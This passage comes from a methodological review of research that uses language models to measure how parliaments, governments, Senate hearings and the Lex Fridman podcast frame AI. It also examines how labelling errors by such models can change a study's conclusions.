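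The parliamentary researchers first searched the speeches for words about AI, automation and related technologies, using a list for each language, and kept 19,411. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified each of these, in its original language, by whether it concerned AI and work. Of the 5,317 that did, 3,076 linked the two directly and the rest linked them more loosely, for example through productivity.

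The search raised the share of relevant speeches from 0.35 per cent to 27 per cent. At 27 per cent, 97 per cent of the speeches flagged by the classifier in the example would be relevant, instead of 31 per cent.

However, the second stage can't recover a speech the search has missed. The researchers therefore made their lists broad, since the model could reject irrelevant speeches later. Even so, a member who complains about "the app that decides when drivers work" may use none of the listed words. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) suggests that merging lists written independently by several people may help somewhat.

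Another option is to search translations. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), which covers 28 European parliaments, needed examples of speeches about public lands, a rare topic. It searched machine translations of the speeches with English keywords, then used GPT-4o to label the results, and found 779 examples. The same keyword list worked for every language, but the search could miss a speech if a term was mistranslated.

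### How far to trust the labels

The lead coder labelled 538 speeches to check the model. The model had a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.96 and a kappa of 0.95 when judging whether a speech concerned AI and work. These scores are consistent with the model finding 154 of about 161 relevant speeches and wrongly accepting five others.

A random sample of 538 speeches from the whole corpus would contain only about two relevant ones, so the coder's sample must have come from a pool with a higher share of relevant speeches, presumably the search results. If so, the recall of 0.96 applies only to the model and doesn't count relevant speeches the search missed. If the search had found only 80 per cent of the relevant speeches, the search and the model together would have found 77 per cent.

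The coders refined the codebook on speeches from different countries and languages, but the validation sample is too small to usefully check each language. It averages 16 speeches per parliament, about five of them relevant. The model could be noticeably worse in Estonian than in English, or the Estonian word list could miss more, without the overall scores showing it. Such differences would distort a ranking of countries more than a comparison of parties, because the statistical models allow for a different average in each country.

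A second coder labelled 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, and the model's agreement with this coder on relevance was still respectable (kappa 0.68). But the main benchmark relies on one person's judgement, so the model's near-perfect score may partly come from a codebook that suited how that person read the speeches.

The model did not receive the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses. This is a sensible precaution, but speakers often reveal their party in what they say, which may bias the model towards finding warnings in a Green politician's speech, for example.

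### Diagnosis and response

Entman's definition of a frame includes both a problem and a remedy, and the researchers labelled these separately, as a diagnosis and a response. The diagnosis is that AI threatens workers or offers an opportunity. The response is what the speaker wants done: regulation and restriction, enablement and investment, training, or compensation (such as income support, shorter working hours or a basic income). A speech saying that AI will eliminate call-centre jobs and asking for retraining courses would be labelled as threat and training. Each speech could receive up to two diagnoses and two responses.

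| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support |

Earlier research had led scholars to expect that people who lose out to new technology would demand compensation. This idea comes up only about 125 times in more than three years of these speeches.

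The small count for compensation may be inaccurate. The model's F1 for responses was 0.88, but this is a micro F1, which pools all the labels and so mostly reflects the common ones. At the corpus's usual rate, the 154 speeches that the coder and the model both accepted would contain about four mentions of compensation, too few to test how well the model detects them. But even if the model had missed half of all the mentions in the corpus, the true share would still be under 5 per cent and the ranking would not change.

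The category names can mislead more than the errors do. The researchers grouped short summaries of the speeches by similarity to see what each category contained. In the regulation category, 23.7 per cent of the content concerned rules designed to be compatible with innovation. Someone who wants light rules so that companies can adopt AI with confidence is hardly asking for restriction. Without this content, the category's share of all responses would fall from 21.8 to about 17 per cent.

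The threat category has a similar problem. Lost jobs and incomes made up 53.1 per cent of it and control over workers 19.5 per cent. But 14.8 per cent was about falling behind in the AI economy, and 12.5 per cent was about gaps in skills. A politician who fears that rival countries will adopt AI faster is worried about having too little AI. The number of threat frames therefore overstates how often speakers presented the technology itself as harmful to workers.

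### Parties, governments and time

Party families raised AI and work about equally often but differed greatly in what they said about it. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates for speeches with a clear diagnosis and can add up to more than 100 because a speech may contain both threat and opportunity.

| Party family | Threat | Opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Less than a third | Regulation |
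| Greens | More common than opportunity | Less common than threat | Regulation and investment about equal |
| Social democrats | About as common as opportunity | About as common as threat | Investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Investment |

In parliament, radical-right parties sounded much like the mainstream right and stressed competitiveness and national strength. This is surprising because studies have repeatedly linked exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties, so they might have been expected to campaign on the threat to jobs. If many of the threats that right-wing speakers raised were about falling behind, the left and right differ even more on danger to workers than the table suggests.

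The social democrats' middle position is an average of two kinds of speech, and few of their speakers actually held it. When they presented AI as a threat, they usually asked for regulation, and when they presented it as an opportunity, they overwhelmingly asked for investment.

Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation, and the two groups mentioned training about equally often. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for party family, country and year, but they were smaller than the differences between party families.

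Ministers have reason to sound confident about an economy they are running. But governing parties may already have been more optimistic than others in their party families before they took office. Tracking parties that moved between opposition and government, as Britain's Labour Party did in 2024, would better test whether being in office changes how politicians talk.

Differences between countries are less certain. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy leaned more towards threat, and those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany more towards opportunity. The comparison includes only countries with at least 25 speeches that had a clear main diagnosis. For a country with only 25, an even split between threat and opportunity would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

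Speeches that matched the search rose from 1.06 per cent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Matching speeches about work therefore roughly tripled, from 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speeches, but were still rare. These figures measure only attention, so they do not show whether speakers became more worried. The 2026 figures also cover only January to April, and some parliaments may debate different subjects in those months.

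### Strategies written to sound hopeful

A government that publishes a national AI strategy has already decided that AI is worth promoting, so the strategy's optimism is partly a convention. Measuring that optimism reveals little about what officials expect.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. It gave all 14 documents the highest rating for their emphasis on development, but its safety ratings varied: high for Morocco and Nigeria, medium to high for five documents, medium for South Africa, and low for the other six.

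The risks discussed in the documents mostly concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little about what they call structural safety, which includes the concentration of power in a few companies or states and advanced AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare. A single count of all mentions of risk would not show this difference.

They considered topic models and trained classifiers but judged the texts too few and too varied in length, language and genre, so they read every document in full. That was a reasonable objection to those methods, which need many texts to learn from. It is weaker against LLM labelling, which needs no training set, although with so few documents a proper check of the labels would still mean reading nearly every document. The essay reports no measure of agreement between its two authors, so it isn't clear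 whether other readers would rate Ghana "medium to high" and South Africa "medium".

The same government can also give safety different prominence in different kinds of text. Iluobe and Selvan rated 35 speeches, press releases and statements separately from the strategies, and nine countries appear in both sets. The public statements gave safety less prominence than the strategies did for four of these countries (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) and more prominence only for South Africa. Ethiopia dropped furthest, from medium-high to low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A researcher's view of how attentive Ethiopia is to safety would therefore depend on whether they collected strategies or speeches.

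Neither kind of text shows what a government does. Iluobe and Selvan warn of an "abundance bias", in which strategies use visionary language that goes beyond what the country can carry out in the near term. The problem extends beyond Africa. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found that ethical aims were common in national strategies around the world but often weakly developed. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that most strategies do not set out how governments will implement them or track progress. A document that promises ethical AI but assigns nobody to supervise it could still score highly on a count of the word "ethics".

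*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the values in AI strategies and the commitments that would put them into practice. Measuring the gap would require comparing the texts with budgets, staff and enforcement.

### Borrowed phrases in the US Senate

Politicians and executives also choose words for their effect on a particular audience. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Working alone, Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

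Close reading can reveal changes that a frame count would not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A coder or a language model would label both statements as opportunity, even though Blumenthal had dropped the qualification.

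The word "regulation" can be just as ambiguous. An IBM executive recommended "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Her proposal would probably count as support for regulation, but it is also an argument against broader rules. Some of the speeches about innovation-friendly regulation in the 33 parliaments may also have been arguments against broader rules.

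Leach argues that senators took up the industry's ideas, but this is harder to establish from the transcripts. In one of the paper's examples, a senior executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed the phrase from that testimony, and both may just have been using a common expression.

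The paper also gives inconsistent figures for industry's share of the witnesses. It lists ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but also says that 21 people testified, which would make industry's share slightly less than half.

No second coder checked the themes, and the paper does not report how often each occurred. Its three themes also leave out warnings, although the witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Altman himself said his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. The analysis shows how people at the hearings defended AI development, but it can't show whether they spent more time expressing hope or alarm.

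### Scoring laws by similarity

Laws and regulations lead to action more directly than speeches do, but there are far too many proposals for legislators to read. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores a document on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust (competition law), and industrial policy. Each subject has its own rubric of weighted items, with 31 items across the five. For example, "Testing and evaluation" makes up 25 per cent of the safety and security score.

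The tool splits a law into overlapping passages of 200 words and turns each into an embedding. It compares every passage with the definition of every rubric item and keeps the highest similarity for each item. The rest of a long law therefore doesn't lower the score from a relevant clause, but a long law also has more passages and so more chances of a high score.

Carvão and colleagues state that the scores show whether a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes it, restricts it or grants an exemption. A bill that requires safety tests and a bill that exempts small companies from them could receive similar scores. Several of the 24 experts they interviewed added that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement, which its wording may not reveal.

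Most scores fell between 40 and 65 out of 100. Carvão and colleagues take this as evidence that AI policies pursue several goals at once, although they acknowledge that embedding programs can compress scores into a narrow range. Their own examples suggest that this effect is severe. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law written to curb the power of large technology companies, scored 50.3 for antitrust, while the AI section of an American defence bill scored 49.3.

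The middle scores may therefore reflect little more than the language most laws share. Scoring laws unrelated to AI or competition, such as fisheries laws, would show how high an irrelevant document can score.

The tool also has trouble distinguishing safety from national security. The 20 documents chosen as examples of safety policy scored an average of 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. The highest score matched the intended subject for 73 of the 91 example documents, but the researchers had used the same documents to develop the rubrics. They then ran the tool on 883 American policy documents. Its counts of antitrust, rights and industrial policy documents were broadly similar to those from two commercial language models, and the main disagreement was over safety and national security.

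Commercial models given the same rubrics tended to spread their scores much further apart than the tool did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the tool gave it 50.3 and 39.2. Carvão and colleagues say that the commercial models reduce a complex law to its main subject, but they do not claim that their own tool is superior. Gemini would give a legislator a clearer answer about what the act mainly covers, though a legislator looking for secondary provisions might prefer the tool. To decide which scores are more accurate, lawyers would have to score a sample of laws without seeing either set.

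## Optimists and pessimists about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast

Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, has interviewed many of the best-known people on both sides of the argument about AI risk on his podcast. Guests typically talk for two or three hours, so listeners hear their reasons as well as their conclusions. By comparison, a witness at a Senate hearing has a few minutes to make a case, and a newspaper usually prints only a sentence or two of what someone said.

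*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to extract the reasons that optimists and pessimists about AI gave on the podcast. The researchers wanted to know which conclusions were optimistic and where the two groups' reasoning diverges. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revised version covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, in which the models found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

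### From a conversation to a list of premises

For most tasks, DeepSeek and Claude answer separately, and a third language model compares their answers and decides the final answer. In the paper's first version, the third model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

A model first divides each transcript into segments of 10 to 20 minutes. DeepSeek and Claude then summarise what each guest says about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's own views. GPT-4.1 checks both summaries against the full transcript and writes a final one. The models then work from this final summary to identify each conclusion, list the premises (the statements that support it) and record how the premises connect. They also assign each conclusion to topics and label its stance as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

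Truong and colleagues distinguish five types of premise. They illustrate their method with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun concludes that it is implausible that a superintelligence would suddenly escape control and kill everyone. Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic and that nobody could adequately control it.

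| Type | Form | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is the case | Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate | Present systems already behave in unintended ways |
| Forecast | X will happen | Society will improve safeguards as AI advances | Superintelligent systems will be unpredictable |
| Causal | X leads to Y | Gradual progress leaves time for safety measures (implicit) | More capable systems can do more harm |
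| Definitional | X means Y | Scenarios that rest on false assumptions are implausible (implicit) | "Existential risk" means the destruction of humanity |
| Evaluative | X is good or bad | None | The destruction of humanity is bad (implicit) |

The models gave LeCun's argument 12 premises and Yampolskiy's 31. Four of LeCun's and seven of Yampolskiy's were implicit, meaning the guest did not state them and the models added them to complete the argument. In the first version, about 96 per cent of arguments had at least one implicit premise. About half of the causal premises and more than 90 per cent of the moral ones were implicit.

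Some of these additions are safe, since Yampolskiy surely thinks human extinction would be bad. Others are more doubtful. When LeCun pointed out that engineers made jet engines safe over decades, the models added the premise that AI safety will follow a similar pattern, but he may have meant only that gradual improvement is possible. The models add premises that make a guest's argument coherent, so they may make a weak argument look stronger than it was.

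Each premise also has a confidence score from 0 to 100, which is the models' estimate of how likely the premise is to be present in the summary. It doesn't measure how sure the guest is that the premise is true.

### Optimistic about what?

A conclusion can belong to several topics, so the 1,943 conclusions produce 3,215 entries in the supplement's count of stances. The table shows some of the larger topics.

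| Topic | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 | 42% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 | 55% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 | 37% |
| Education and knowledge | 56 | 28 | 11 | 59% |
| Pace of AI development | 218 | 125 | 84 | 51% |
| Alignment and control | 102 | 164 | 58 | 31% |
| Concentration of power | 25 | 101 | 12 | 18% |
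| Misinformation and manipulation | 11 | 89 | 14 | 10% |
| All topics | 1,184 | 1,375 | 656 | 37% |

The guests were sharply divided on existential risk, and only 8 per cent of their conclusions about it were neutral. But they were much gloomier about misinformation, where pessimistic conclusions outnumbered optimistic ones by eight to one, and the concentration of power, where the ratio was four to one. An overall optimism score for the podcast would therefore depend heavily on which topics came up.

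The same person can be an optimist on one topic and a pessimist on another. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun dismisses extinction scenarios but calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

On existential risk, the "optimistic" arguments include eight that the real danger is people misusing AI, five that other threats such as nuclear war or engineered diseases deserve attention first, and four that AI's social and economic harms matter more than a distant catastrophe. These 17 make up about a sixth of the optimistic arguments in the supplement's catalogue, though the people who made them were often worried about something else.

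Another optimistic argument is that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by disease, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose. Four more are based on the idea that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if humans died out. In these arguments, "optimistic about existential risk" does not mean "expects humanity to survive".

The line between optimism and pessimism is also inconsistent. One guest's complaint that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts people from present harms is classed as pessimistic, while a very similar complaint about elites' focus on existential risk is classed as optimistic. The optimistic side also includes an argument that automating low-paid work raises the risk of inequality, although policy could offset it.

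The two versions of the paper show how much the procedure affects the results. The first covered the podcast up to episode 465 and found 30 conclusions about jobs, of which 7 were optimistic, 6 pessimistic and 17 neutral. The revision added only 28 episodes but found 120 conclusions about jobs, and the neutral share fell from 57 to 15 per cent. The new episodes are too few to plausibly explain this. One known change is that the revision allows each conclusion several topics instead of one, but that alone would not make neutral conclusions so rare. Most of the shift from neutral to optimistic must come from how the researchers and their models sorted the same conversations.

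### Where opponents part

To find the source of a disagreement, the models pair each optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from another guest. For each pair, they check whether the conclusions conflict, then list the points where the premises behind them clash. A clash that does not depend on an earlier one is a root disagreement.

The next table gives each type's share of root disagreements, with its share of all premises in brackets.

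| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

On existential risk, causal claims account for 40.1 per cent of root disagreements and forecasts for 25.7 per cent, both well above their shares of all premises. Guests cite many facts but seldom dispute each other's, and they disagree more about what those facts lead to. On jobs, they most often disagree about forecasts, such as whether new jobs will replace old ones. Values matter more in arguments about relationships, where optimists may see an AI companion as a comfort to lonely people and pessimists may see it as a poor imitation of a friend.

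The comparison with premises is necessary because a common type would produce more clashes even if the clashes were random. For each pair, the expected share of a type is:

expected share = (optimist's premises of that type + pessimist's premises of that type) / all premises of both

Two of LeCun's 12 premises are causal, as are six of Yampolskiy's 31, so the expected causal share for this pair is 8/43, or about 19 per cent. The researchers average this figure over all the pairs.

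Implicit premises distort this baseline. The models attributed to Yampolskiy five evaluative premises that he did not state and that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that extinction is bad and that extreme suffering is bad. These premises raise the expected share of evaluative disagreements for this pair from zero to 12 per cent. Evaluative disagreements may therefore be less common than expected partly because the models added values that almost everyone shares.

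The first version concluded that neither the debate about extinction nor the one about jobs involved significant disagreement over moral values. It traced only 1 per cent of disagreements on existential risk to moral premises, while the revision traces 11 per cent to evaluative premises. The two categories may not be equivalent, because "evaluative" also covers disputes such as whether anyone can validly assign a probability to extinction, which is hardly a moral question. The share of definitional disagreements fell from 17 to 4 per cent, although both versions cover most of the same episodes. The shares of causal, forecast and factual disagreements on existential risk are much the same in both.

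The type of a premise can also depend on its wording. The models traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to two premises, that design can control AI's behaviour and that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. They classed the disagreement as factual because both premises are worded as claims about what is currently true. If Yampolskiy had said "We will never be able to control a superintelligence", the same belief would have been a forecast. The wording matters because Truong and colleagues hope that identifying a disagreement's type will help people choose how to resolve it. Research can settle some disputes about present facts, but nobody can yet test a superintelligence.

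The dispute about whether AI can be controlled may not be the root disagreement. According to Truong and colleagues, LeCun thinks AI can be controlled because it will develop gradually, while Yampolskiy thinks it can't because its abilities emerge unpredictably from training. Their dispute about control would then depend on a disagreement about how AI develops, which should be the root by the paper's own definition. Elsewhere, the first version describes the whole debate on existential risk in terms of this deeper division, between people who see AI as something engineers design and people who see it as something that emerges with properties nobody planned.

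Many opponents don't contradict each other. The analysis of root disagreements includes about 81 per cent of the pairs that the models compared on existential risk, but only 35 per cent on jobs and 25 per cent on relationships. The most common optimistic argument about jobs, which 17 guests made, is that AI will take over routine tasks and free people for more creative work. That could be true even if the gains go to a few people and widen inequality, which is the most common pessimistic argument. In the first version, the models found a disagreement in 93 per cent of pairs on jobs, although there were only 42 pairs.

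The pairs are also artificial, since most of these people were never in a room together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, appeared in episode 83, and Guillaume Verdon, a critic of fears about AI, appeared in episode 407. Ten guests argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but a guest who said so in 2018 had seen much weaker systems than one who said it in 2026. Some guests whose forecasts conflict might have agreed if they had spoken in the same year.

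The number of pairs makes the results look more precise than they are. The analysis of existential risk has 7,477 pairs, but they come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one odd conclusion can affect as many as 106 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the excess of causal claims over their expected share would be 10.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Truong and colleagues also resampled the conclusions at random 2,000 times, which widened the interval to between 6.4 and 16.9 points. For jobs, the interval runs from 0.4 to 17.3 points, so the excess could be negligible. Resampling conclusions still treats two conclusions by the same guest as independent, so even these intervals may be too narrow.

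### More pessimism, or different guests

According to the supplement, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rose by about 47 per cent after ChatGPT's release, with all topics combined. If 40 per cent of conclusions had been pessimistic before, for example, just under 50 per cent would have been afterwards. The true increase in this example could be anywhere from 2 to 17 percentage points. Pessimism rose in most individual topics, but none of these changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 23 topics.

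In a second analysis, by episode number, pessimistic conclusions became more common relative to neutral ones, while the ratio of optimistic to neutral conclusions stayed about the same. This implies that optimistic conclusions fell as a share of the total. The trend remained when the researchers adjusted for the topic of each conclusion, so later guests talking more about gloomy subjects doesn't fully explain it.

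It may still be a trend in invitations. Fridman chooses the guests, and the supplement's statistical model shows that different professions gave very different answers. For male guests at an average point in the series, its coefficients imply these shares:

| Guest's background | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Industry leader | 45% | 35% | 20% |
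| Creative or media | 25% | 65% | 10% |

If all the conclusions came from academics one year and half came from industry leaders the next, the pessimistic share would fall from 51 to 43 per cent even if nobody changed their mind. That fall of eight percentage points is nearly as large as the change after ChatGPT.

The researchers adjusted for profession and gender, which removes this effect. But academics disagree with each other about AI, and the adjustment can't show whether Fridman invited more of the worried ones after 2022 or whether they became more willing to come. Comparing what returning guests said before and after ChatGPT's release would be a better test. The first version counted 408 speakers in 463 episodes, so some guests returned, though perhaps too few to give a clear answer.

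The guests are also not a random sample of the public, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. In the first version, about 88 per cent of those who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60 per cent were academics or technology executives. The researchers defend studying them on the grounds that such people influence public opinion. The results can therefore describe arguments that many people have heard, but not how many people believe them.

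Studying several podcasts would help separate one host's choices from a wider change. For *AI Talk as a Fraction of Podcast Discourse*, Dollman (2025) collected the complete archives of *80,000 Hours*, *All-In*, *The Ezra Klein Show* and *Hard Fork*. The unfinished project measures how much of each podcast is about AI, which can't be measured in a study that begins with conclusions about AI. AI's share of *80,000 Hours* episodes grew, but Dollman notes that the podcast's makers were deliberately shifting their focus to AI. *The Ezra Klein Show* had so few episodes about AI that a chart of percentages seemed pointless, even though Klein takes the subject seriously.

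The four measures are not directly comparable. Dollman used the publisher's keywords for *80,000 Hours*, time stamps for *All-In*, classified transcript sections for *Hard Fork*, and one judgement per episode for *The Ezra Klein Show*. A ten-minute discussion of AI might therefore count for one podcast but not another.

The planned next stage would label a speaker's attitude to AI as positive, negative or neutral. Separate labels would record whether the speaker thinks progress is fast and whether they discuss AI that could transform society. This separation is useful because optimists and pessimists often both expect rapid progress, but LeCun is reassured partly because he expects gradual progress.

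### What speech loses on the way to a label

Software that analyzes newspaper articles can attribute an opinion to someone the article only mentions. Podcasts mostly avoid this error because it is usually clear who is talking, but speech creates other problems.

The first is the transcript. People make the official transcripts, which carry a warning that they may contain errors. For the first version, Truong and colleagues could download only 80 of these and produced the other 383 with automatic transcription software whose makers report an accuracy of 98 per cent. At 150 words a minute, a three-hour conversation has 27,000 words, so about 540 would be wrong. Most of these mistakes are harmless, but a missing "not" can make a pessimistic statement read as optimistic.

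The summary removes much more. According to the chapter times in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, the discussion of "AI doomers" lasts almost 16 minutes, or perhaps 2,400 words. In the summary, LeCun's conclusion about such scenarios has 12 one-sentence premises. Truong and colleagues wanted the summaries to filter out digressions and fragmented delivery, which they describe as noise, but people often express doubt this way. A guest might say, "I mean, could it go badly? Sure, maybe, I go back and forth on this." If the summary says that the guest believes AI could go badly, it keeps the possibility but loses the indecision, and a neutral speaker may be classified as a pessimist.

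Irony is harder still, because a transcript doesn't preserve tone of voice. Some jokes are obvious in print, but a guest who says "I'm sure the companies will handle it responsibly" might be sincere or sarcastic. Guests also describe ideas they don't hold. The pessimistic side of the catalogue includes four arguments that hostile machines will rise up, as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. These may be the guests' own predictions, but a guest's explanation of a film's plot could be summarized the same way.

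Answers also depend on the question. A guest whom Fridman asks for the worst possible outcome will describe a disaster, but the same guest might describe a cure for cancer if asked what gives them hope. Neither answer shows which outcome the guest thinks is more likely. Fridman also states his own views, telling listeners in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jaron Lanier* that he is "more optimistic" than his guest about building AI systems that serve people's long-term interests. His questions may have changed over eight years as his views and the technology did, although the researchers treat him as a constant across the interviews.

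Leaving the host out of the summaries makes this difficult to check. If Fridman says, "So you don't think it will kill us all?" and the guest replies, "Right, exactly," only Fridman has put the opinion into words. The model has to either attribute his words to the guest or omit the guest's opinion. If it does the former, a reader of the summary cannot tell that the guest only agreed with a suggestion.

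Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a list of premises. But the reviewers worked from the summaries, so they could not have noticed missing qualifications or jokes summarized as serious claims.

The supplement gives agreement rates between the models for the later steps. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74 per cent of the conflicts in the final results, or 60 per cent if they also had to locate the conflict in the same premises. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type 85 per cent of the time. They therefore both found, and agreed on the type of, about 63 per cent of the conflicts (85 per cent of 74 per cent). Even where the models agree, they may both have relied on the same mistaken summary.

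People could check the whole process by listening to a random sample of recordings and labelling each guest's stance before seeing the models' answers. They would also need to hear the questions and have a label for undecided guests.

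## How labelling errors by language models change a study's conclusions

Researchers who label texts with a language model usually report how well its labels match people's. Readers also need to know whether the study would have reached the same conclusion if people had labelled every text. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts for each task, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

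Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts. One is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and another is that tweets containing "Trump" are more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with human labels, which they treated as the truth, and again with each set of machine labels. They called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time (p < 0.05).

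Machine labels can lead to four kinds of error. The examples below are invented and concern the share of AI articles with a risk frame before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Error | Result with human labels | Result with machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | No significant change | Significant rise |
| False negative (Type II) | Significant rise | No significant change |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | Significant rise | Significant fall |
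| Wrong size (Type M) | Rise of 5 points | Rise of 9 points |

GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a false positive for 26 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time. Averaging the error rates for these two groups gives a 31 per cent overall risk of a wrong conclusion. For the smallest models the risk was 50 per cent, barely below the 53 per cent for labels assigned at random.

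The risk was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour, but with some models it was over 65 per cent for certain tasks that involved classifying frames or political ideology. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41 per cent on average.

If half of the hypotheses researchers test are true, GPT-4o's error rates imply that about a third of the significant results based on its labels would be false or have the wrong sign. Because researchers mostly publish significant results, this share is a better guide than the 31 per cent to the chance that a published finding is wrong.

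If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the machine labels give 0.04, the test counts this as a false positive, although the two results are nearly identical. Such cases help explain why the false positive rate approached 70 per cent when the human p-value was just above 0.05. But errors were also common when the p-value was far from the threshold.

### What predicts an error

Baumann and colleagues describe closeness to the significance threshold as the strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion, but in their own breakdown it accounted for 10 per cent of the variation they could explain. Whether there was a significant difference to find accounted for 57 per cent, the task for 21 per cent and the model's accuracy for 8 per cent. All the predictors together explained only 15 per cent of the total variation, so a researcher could not use them to tell which conclusions were wrong.

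The type of prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation, but wording may still matter. The analysis compared prompts with and without examples, and brief prompts with detailed ones, rather than individual wordings. It also held accuracy constant, so if a better prompt made the labels more accurate, the improvement was attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt.

The choice of model and prompt can change a study's result. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 per cent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 per cent. A dishonest researcher could try many combinations and report only the one that gave the desired answer.

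However, each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, some of which used tiny models that a reviewer would probably question. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference. This figure is a better guide to what someone could get published.

### Accurate models with lopsided errors

A highly accurate model can still distort a study's conclusions if it makes more errors in one group of texts than in another. Yang and Wang (2026) show this in *Benchmark Illusion* with a simulated study of a drug's side effects, in which the true effect is 1.0. Labels with random errors in 15 per cent of the records gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were almost 94 per cent accurate, but the set that mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug gave an estimate of 0.37, and the set that mostly missed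 them in patients who did not gave 1.43. Similarly, a model that misses risk frames mainly in tabloids would make quality newspapers seem more focused on AI's risks by comparison.

Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel economic news from Russia's largest state-owned television network. The original study, which used labels from online workers, found that reports were more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. One of the two, Gemma-3-27B, labelled half of the news items differently from GPT-OSS-120B, whose labels supported the original finding. The task was close to frame analysis because it required deciding whom a report credited or blamed.

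In their other, less dramatic example, eight models graded essays from a trial of a literacy programme, and every model's grades indicated that the programme helped. But the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders. The model whose grades correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate.

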